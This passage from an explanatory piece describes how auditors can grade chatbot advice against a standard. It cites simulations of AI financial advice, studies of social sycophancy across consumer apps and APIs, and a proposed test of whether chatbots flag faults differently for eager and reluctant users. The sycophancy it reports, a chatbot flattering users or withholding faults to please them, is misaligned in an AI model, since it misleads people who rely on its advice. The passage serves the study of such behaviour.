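Auditors can grade advice against a standard instead of waiting for outcomes. For example, Choukhmane and colleagues simulated the lives of people who followed AI financial advice and compared the results with standard economic models.

The method revealed faults that a single user would struggle to notice, such as relying heavily on round numbers and rules of thumb. It also showed that the model did more than repeat what users said. MIT Sloan reports that 83% of the answers discussed keeping money within easy reach, although only 6% of people had raised it.

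Researchers can repeat an audit like this on each new model by asking it the same questions. Choukhmane and colleagues got similar results from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and the more recent GPT-5.6 Terra. The method works less well where experts disagree about what good advice is, as they do about marriage. Even then, auditors could grade parts of the advice. For example, they could give a chatbot a hundred café plans, each with a known fault, half from enthusiastic users and half from reluctant ones, and count how often it mentions the fault to each group.

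Auditors would need to test chatbots as people actually use them. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* found that social sycophancy differed between consumer apps and the programming interfaces that researchers often use instead. Which? used a clean browser for each test in September 2025. This made the comparison fair but may understate how sycophantic a chatbot becomes with someone it has talked to for a year.

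A well-designed audit could still change what the woman should do. If it raised her confidence from 50% to 80% that her chatbot was good, following the chatbot's advice would have an expected success rate of 58%, and she should defer to it on questions like those the audit covered. She would need about eight good results in a row to become that confident from her own experience.
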